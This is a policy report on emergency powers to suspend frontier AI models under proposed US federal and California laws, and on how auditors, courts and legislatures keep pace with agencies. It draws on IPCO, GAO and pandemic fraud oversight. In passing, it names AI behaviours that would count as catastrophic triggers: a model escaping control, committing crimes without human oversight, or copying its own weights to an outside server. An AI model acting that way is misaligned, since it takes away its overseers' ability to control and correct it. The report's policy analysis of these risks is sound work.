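The FRONTIER Act's July version has the most detailed emergency procedure. It reached Congress seven weeks after a discussion draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill text published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful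 human oversight or escaping control.

The secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the fault unless the danger was too imminent to allow it. A final order would need a full written finding and would last 90 days, renewable only with a fresh finding. The secretary would have to give reasons for every order and state what would end it. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of each order.

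These terms address most of the criticisms of the June order. They would also have made Anthropic's main argument, that other public models could find the same flaws, legally important, because the definition covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". The government would have had to test that claim. It might also have had to use the bill's procedure, which would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. A secretary could still try to avoid the procedure by describing the danger as an export problem.

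The weakest part of the FRONTIER Act is review. The summary provides for an expedited hearing but sets no deadline for a decision, and the hearing takes place inside the department that issued the order. The 45-day limit is longer than the 26 days in the worked example and slightly longer than the median gap between Anthropic's launches. With a final order added, a model could be off the market for 135 days before the secretary had to make a fresh finding. Congress could add a five-day check like the FAA's, carried out by judges outside the Commerce Department. The Act handles expiry better than the aviation system, where an emergency revocation of a pilot's certificate has no end date.

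Its evidence would come partly from independent verification organisations, which the largest developers would have to hire. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary. But a developer that chooses and pays its monitor has some of the influence Boeing had over the employees who acted for the FAA. The bill provides for government licensing of the monitors and an annual GAO report on their independence. Their independence would be better protected if the under secretary assigned them and they were paid through a common fund.

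The bill also gives the under secretary 180 days to make each of three rules, on developers' safety frameworks, on the licensing of monitors and on which modifications count. The under secretary can meet those deadlines only by preparing early. An official who published a proposal on day 60 and allowed 60 days for comments would have 60 days left to read them, write the final rule and get it through White House review. Missing the deadline would tempt the agency to claim good cause for skipping notice and comment, but courts do not accept a deadline alone as good cause.

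Representative Lori Trahan released a revised version in November. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it adds a risk category for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own more capable successors, and leaves states free to pass stronger laws. The July version would have barred many new state rules on frontier AI.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies use or sell them. The evaluators would not rely on developers for their pay, and the agency would hear of dangers sooner. The commerce secretary could stop a model that poses a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The announcement promises due process but does not set a time limit for an order or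 name a reviewer. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that the phrase is a standard of judgement, not a measurement. The FAA's trigger is also a standard of judgement, but decades of cases show what its words mean.

The order in which SAFE's parts take effect is a bigger problem. Hashim and colleagues point out that the emergency power would begin almost immediately, while most other measures would start after 18 months. In the meantime, the secretary could halt a model before there are safety standards to define an unacceptable danger, and largely without the evaluators meant to find one. Congress could reduce this gap by giving the emergency power a temporary trigger, a fixed expiry and a review deadline from the first day.

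Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further and requires approval before any advanced model is released. This makes clear who decides and when, and developers would no longer have to guess whether a voluntary review was really a licence. But every model would have to wait, including the harmless ones, so the deadline matters more than in the other bills. Congress has to decide what happens if the regulator misses it. Automatic approval could let a dangerous model through when the office was overworked, while automatic refusal would remove the regulator's reason to hurry. A compromise would be to allow release to a limited group of users until the regulator decided.

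A separate bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). It would also require companies to report incidents and keep forensic records, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. The records would make later review much easier. But if the bill passed alongside the July version of the FRONTIER Act, Homeland Security and Commerce would both claim a power that the FRONTIER Act reserves for Commerce.

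### California's proposals

California may act before Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a tougher AI bill two years earlier, ordered new safety plans in September (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The agencies' recommendations came out on 18 November, 61 days later. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that they would give the state authority to order an emergency shutdown, set basic safety standards, require continuing third-party oversight and cap recursive self-improvement. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on them with the legislature from January. The state attorney general and a state senator have also proposed AI "speed limits" (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

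State law could be slower than the recommendations. A California bill normally takes effect the following January, so one passed in 2027 would start in 2028. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that an urgency clause would avoid the wait but needs a two-thirds vote. Moses also expects the US Justice Department, which has a team challenging state AI laws, to resist binding safety requirements.

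Monitors may be harder to find than votes. One California law creates a voluntary class of government-approved auditors, with the criteria due by May 2027, and another creates a registry of AI auditors from 2029. If the state made monitoring compulsory in 2028, developers would have to choose monitors a year before the registry opened. The federal deadline is even sooner, since the White House's SI Force (for "super intelligence") has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Companies with less than a month to choose will probably turn to auditors they already know.

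Emergency triggers will also need to be based on evidence, which California has begun to collect. Its 2025 law SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later rules while companies still design their own safeguards. The state could use these reports to define specific triggers, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside server, instead of leaving "emergency" undefined.

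The legislature could model emergency AI orders on California's procedure for suspending dangerous doctors. The medical board must ask an administrative law judge for an interim suspension. In an urgent case the judge can suspend the doctor without notice, but the doctor is then entitled to a hearing within 20 days, and the suspension lapses if the board does not file formal charges in time. For AI, the state agency could bring its test results to a judge with technical advisers, and the judge could sign an order the same day.

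## Can auditors, courts and legislatures keep pace with the bodies they oversee?

A judge reviewing an emergency order already knows the order exists. Auditors and legislators often have to find out what an agency has done before they can ask whether it was right, and they usually have far fewer staff than the agency.

### Inspections and complaints

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) described two ways for a legislature to watch its agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, legislators actively look for problems by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up a system that lets citizens and interest groups monitor an agency, and then respond to complaints.

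McCubbins and Schwartz argued that responding to complaints is more efficient than routine inspections, which are expensive and mostly examine conduct that nobody minds, so a Congress that seldom inspects has not necessarily given up on oversight. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, partly supports them, finding that Congress oversees agencies more often and in more ways than scholars had assumed. But MacDonald (2023), in *The Rise and Fall of Congressional Oversight of the Bureaucracy*, found that oversight by one House committee, Energy and Commerce, fell substantially from the late 1980s. Its hearings increasingly dealt with policies instead of officials' conduct.

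People can complain about a decision only if they know about it and understand what is wrong with it. If officials wrongly restrict a frontier AI model, its developer will complain the same day, but the people harmed by a dangerous model that officials wrongly cleared in secret may never learn that anyone made a decision. An overseer who waits for complaints will therefore hear mainly that the regulator is too strict. Even the members of Congress who protested CAISI's pause on publication learned of it from a newspaper.

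Random inspection partly solves this. If an agency makes 200 secret decisions a year and gets ten badly wrong, an inspector who reads 20 chosen at random has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of the ten. The Civil Service Commission's regular checks on the AI Security Institute's appointments work in a similar way, since they do not depend on a rejected candidate complaining.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) oversees how about 600 public bodies use covert powers such as phone tapping. In 2024 it carried out 393 inspections but received only three new disclosures from people with concerns, according to the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). One disclosure was unsubstantiated, one lacked enough information to investigate, and one was still open. Yet when IPCO asked MI5 and GCHQ, the domestic security and signals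 intelligence agencies, to check their USB sticks and laptops, both were unable to find a considerable number of them. An outsider could hardly have complained about these losses. Most of the missing devices were encrypted or needed a PIN.

### Reviewing urgent warrants

IPCO also reviews decisions quickly enough to keep up with operations. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister normally needs the approval of a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, before a warrant to intercept someone's communications takes effect. In an urgent case, the minister can issue the warrant first. Section 24 of the Act, *Approval of warrants issued in urgent cases* (2018), then gives the commissioner until the end of the third working day after the day of issue to approve or refuse it.

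If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends, and the commissioner can order officials to destroy what they collected. Even an approved urgent warrant lapses after five working days unless the minister renews it. Similar rules cover warrants to hack phones and computers, which the law calls equipment interference. The refusals below cover both ordinary and urgent applications.

| Warrants in 2024 | Approved | Urgent | Refused |
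|---|---|---|---|
| Interception | 3,058 | 264 (9%) | 1 |
| Equipment interference | 3,028 | 565 (19%) | 8 |

Even if all nine refusals concerned urgent warrants, commissioners would have refused only about 1% of urgent warrants. Commissioners may be too deferential, or officials may apply carefully because they know a judge will review their applications. There is some support for the second explanation. Across all the powers they review, commissioners refused 13 applications but asked for more information in 93 cases, and most of those applicants supplied it or revised the application. Commissioners must also by law apply the principles of judicial review, so they don't decide the case afresh. IPCO could learn more by having a second commissioner decide a random sample of applications without seeing the first decision.

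Officials can also start calling ordinary work urgent. Police forces and other bodies ask IPCO for communications data, such as who called whom and when, and can mark a request as needing a decision within six hours. The share they marked this way more than doubled between 2019 and April 2024, when it reached 25%. IPCO found that some were misusing the label and delaying routine requests. After it raised this with them and with police chiefs, the share fell to 18% by November. An AI regulator with an emergency route should expect the same to happen, and would need to publish how often it uses the route.

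Quick review also needs enough reviewers. Requests to IPCO for communications data rose by 45% between 2020 and 2024, but the Home Secretary cut its funding for 2025/26 by about 4%, to £15.31 million. IPCO warned that further cuts would probably mean shallower or less frequent inspections, or slower decisions.

### Auditing money as it goes out

US auditors tried to keep up with pandemic spending by reporting on it repeatedly. The CARES Act of March 2020, the main relief law, led to $107 million in funding for the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to carry out what it called real-time oversight. By autumn 2022 the GAO had issued 180 reports, testimonies and other products and made 368 recommendations (GAO, 2022).

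The Paycheck Protection Program, which opened in April 2020, tested this approach. It lent money to small businesses and forgave the loans if borrowers met certain conditions. To pay quickly, the Small Business Administration (SBA) let lenders rely on borrowers' statements that they qualified. In its first pandemic report, in June, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) warned that this increased the potential for fraud and recommended a plan to deal with it. GAO also complained that the SBA had withheld critical loan data. An SBA spokesman replied that the report "minimizes the historic work" the agency had done, according to Banking Dive. GAO's *Paycheck Protection Program* (2021) records that the SBA later added compliance checks for applications submitted in 2021.

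A warning within three months is very quick for an audit. But by the end of June 2020 lenders had approved about $520 billion of the roughly $800 billion the programme eventually lent. Agencies were also slow to act on GAO's advice. In March 2021 they had not fully implemented 38 of its 44 earlier recommendations (GAO, 2021), and four years later 200 recommendations were open (GAO, 2025).

GAO credits its pandemic work with at least $43.9 billion in financial benefits. Like the savings claimed by Britain's Government Digital Service, this figure depends on a guess about what agencies would have done without that work. But even if GAO's work produced only a tenth of that amount, the benefit would still be about 40 times the $107 million.

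Congress also created the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a group of inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies. It holds more than a billion records from 70 data sources. In one case, its analysts looked for hidden links among people who had borrowed through Blueacorn, a company that processed loan applications. The search raised the number of potential suspects from 210 to 1,596 and the estimated fraud from $13.6 million to $111.5 million, according to the committee's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026).

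The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee reported its largest finding in June 2025. It took a random sample of 662,000 identity records from 67.5 million successful applications to three relief programmes and asked the Social Security Administration to check them. The details did not match in 23,854 records, about 4%. The committee's *Fraud Prevention Alert* estimates from this sample that the programmes paid $79 billion to applicants using potentially stolen or invalid Social Security numbers.

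Some of that money probably went to honest people. In 79% of the mismatched records, the name didn't match, which may be because of a nickname or a misspelling. Only 9% involved a number that the Social Security Administration had never issued. But the estimate also leaves things out, since most of the Paycheck Protection Program records had no date of birth to check and the committee set aside 11,514 records of people who had since died. The Social Security Administration said the law barred it from sharing dates of death, so the committee could not yet tell whether those people had been alive when they applied.

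The Social Security Administration checked the whole sample in less than a week, years after most of the money had gone. The committee's director told Congress in January 2026 that its work had recovered more than $500 million, less than 1% of the estimated $79 billion. The committee is now piloting AI software that can screen about 20,000 applications a second before payment. But that January, the Treasury's own checking system, Do Not Pay, still could not look up Social Security numbers in other federal databases (Heckman, 2026, *Pandemic watchdog builds fraud prevention AI engine*). Agencies need to negotiate data-sharing agreements before the next emergency. Congress has extended the committee's life to 2034, which gives it time to press agencies to do so.

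### Committees that can read the secrets

Auditors can publish most of what they learn about loans, but for intelligence work, legislatures usually rely on a few members who may read classified files. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine such members, from both Houses of Parliament. The agencies can ask it to cut passages from a report, but must show what harm publication would do. If the committee rejects a request and an agency still expects serious damage, the agency's head has to argue the case in person. Asterisks show readers where each cut was made. The prime minister then checks the report before Parliament receives it.

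This protects secrets but is slow. The committee finished its report on Iran in November 2023 and published it in July 2025, partly because an election interrupted the checks. At Anthropic's 2026 pace, a developer would launch about 14 models in those 20 months. Politics can add to the delay. The committee's report on Russian influence was due in March 2019, but a later committee published it after the December 2019 election. The Institute for Government attributes the delay to the report's conclusions rather than to the secrets in it.

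The committee's staff allocation also fell from 15.1 posts in 2013 to nine in 2024/25, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025), while annual spending by the bodies it oversees rose to £3 billion more than in 2014. The Cabinet Office employs the committee's staff, although the committee oversees two Cabinet Office units. The committee wrote that these problems had at times left it unable to perform its statutory functions. In April 2026 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the Cabinet Office had agreed to the increase in money and staff that the committee wanted, according to Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026).

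The committee's remit is another problem, because it is based on a 2013 government list of bodies that, as of March 2025, did not include the AI Security Institute. Ordinary select committees can question the institute, but they have no routine access to classified material.

Access to secrets has not always been enough to uncover wrongdoing. In 2007 the committee found no evidence that British agencies had been complicit in extraordinary rendition, the secret transfer of suspects to countries where they might face torture. In 2011, after Muammar Gaddafi's government fell, researchers and journalists found letters in Tripoli showing that MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had helped hand over Libyan dissidents. A later committee reported in 2018 that British agencies had suggested, planned or agreed to 28 rendition operations, but it had ended its inquiry early because the government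 would not let it question the officers it needed.

Secrecy rules have kept American legislators from telling the public about a problem they knew of. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, knew that the National Security Agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans but could not say so. In March 2013 he publicly asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the agency collected data of any kind on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." The public learned otherwise in June, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents. A secret court had repeatedly approved the collection after hearing only the government's side.

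Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and changed how the court works. The court can now hear from outside specialists in privacy or communications technology, and the government must publish the court's significant opinions with secrets removed, or at least an unclassified summary. A committee that oversees classified tests of AI models could also publish summaries, stating how many models officials examined, how many they restricted and whether the committee thought any decision was wrong, without revealing the test questions.

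IPCO's experience shows that an overseer also needs the power to demand documents. After an inspection in November 2023, the Foreign Office refused to show it papers that officials had cited when seeking permission for operations overseas. The foreign secretary upheld the refusal, the first IPCO had met from any public body, in July 2024. IPCO then used its legal power to compel disclosure, but it got the papers only in September 2024, about ten months after the inspection, when a new foreign secretary released them.

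### Finding people who understand the technology

An overseer with access to every file may still not know what to look for. From the 1970s the US Congress had its own specialists in the Office of Technology Assessment. A bipartisan board of senators and representatives governed the office, which produced about 750 studies on subjects from missile defence to genetics. In 1995 a new Republican majority that had promised to shrink government withdrew the office's funding of about $22 million a year. Critics said the office was slow and duplicated other work, and some Republicans resented its sceptical reports on missile defence.

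The critics were partly right that the office was slow. A major assessment often took 18 months or more, which would be too slow for judging a new AI model but fast enough for questions that outlast any one model, such as what independent testing costs. Congress could revive the office by funding it, because it never repealed the founding law. The office's closest successor is a science and technology team that GAO set up in 2019, which also advises members of Congress. The Congressional Research Service does some of the same work. Neither body answers to a board of legislators who choose which technologies to study.

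Auditors have shown they can examine algorithms themselves. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine algorithms the Dutch government was using and found that six failed its basic requirements. IPCO has a panel of technical experts, some of whom joined its inspections of MI5, GCHQ and several police forces in 2024. The panel also helped IPCO define which uses of AI it should oversee. Inspectors now apply that definition, which includes AI features in ordinary office software. The US pandemic committee used a special hiring power to recruit data scientists, much as Britain's AI Security Institute relied on class approvals.

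Legislatures have done less. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee wants to spend part of its funding increase on subject experts. Other British committees can call witnesses from AI companies, but their members must be able to recognise an evasive answer. In September 2025 leaders of the US House of Representatives announced that staff would get Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant. It may help them read documents faster, but a Microsoft product is a questionable source of advice on how to regulate companies like Microsoft.

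Overseers need a few people who can choose the right records and repeat some of the work, but they don't need to match the agencies' expertise. Inspect, the UK institute's testing software, is free, so an auditor with one capable engineer and clearance to see the test questions could rerun a sample of the institute's evaluations and compare the scores. Deciding whether the institute tested for the right dangers would be harder, and the auditor might need outside scientists for that.

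### Can an overseer get too close?

Auditors traditionally review decisions after they are made, partly to protect their judgement. An auditor who attends a project's monthly meetings may come to share its aims, and may later have to judge decisions that followed the auditor's own advice. Officials can also cite the auditor's presence as proof that nothing was wrong.

IPCO's experience with the computer system that stores intercepted material suggests that this danger is manageable. The Home Office planned to replace the ageing system in 2020, restarted the project in 2021 and dropped its central replacement in July 2024. IPCO's chief executive attended the programme's board as an observer, but IPCO still told the prime minister that the lack of a coherent plan was "unacceptable". Attending the meetings had not produced a new system, however. GAO also remained blunt in its repeated reports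 on the SBA.

GAO's auditing standards forbid auditors to take on management's responsibilities. An auditor can tell an agency that it lacks a check on borrowers' identities, but the agency has to design the check. Auditors can also put their advice in writing, so that others can see later whether they are auditing their own suggestion. IPCO has a more awkward arrangement, because its commissioners approve warrants and its inspectors then examine how agencies use them. The inspectors can criticise MI5 freely, but have less reason to ask whether a commissioner should have refused a warrant.

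Outside complaints help correct such blind spots. In 2025 the prime minister directed IPCO to investigate how MI5 came to give false evidence, in a case about an agent known as X, to the High Court and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. A BBC reporter had exposed the falsehood with his notes and a recording of a call with MI5. Courts can review quickly and still get the facts wrong if only the government has them, as also happened in the litigation over DOGE and Social Security data.

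Control over overseers' budgets and jobs threatens their independence more than frequent contact with the bodies they oversee. The Home Secretary sets the budget of IPCO, which inspects the Home Office. President Trump was able to dismiss about 17 inspectors general in a week. Britain's National Audit Office is better protected, because a commission of MPs examines its budget and puts it to Parliament. Parliament could fund oversight of AI bodies the same way and link the amount to those bodies' spending. One per cent of the AI Security Institute's £66 million a year would be £660,000, enough for four engineers at the top of the institute's 2025 pay range.
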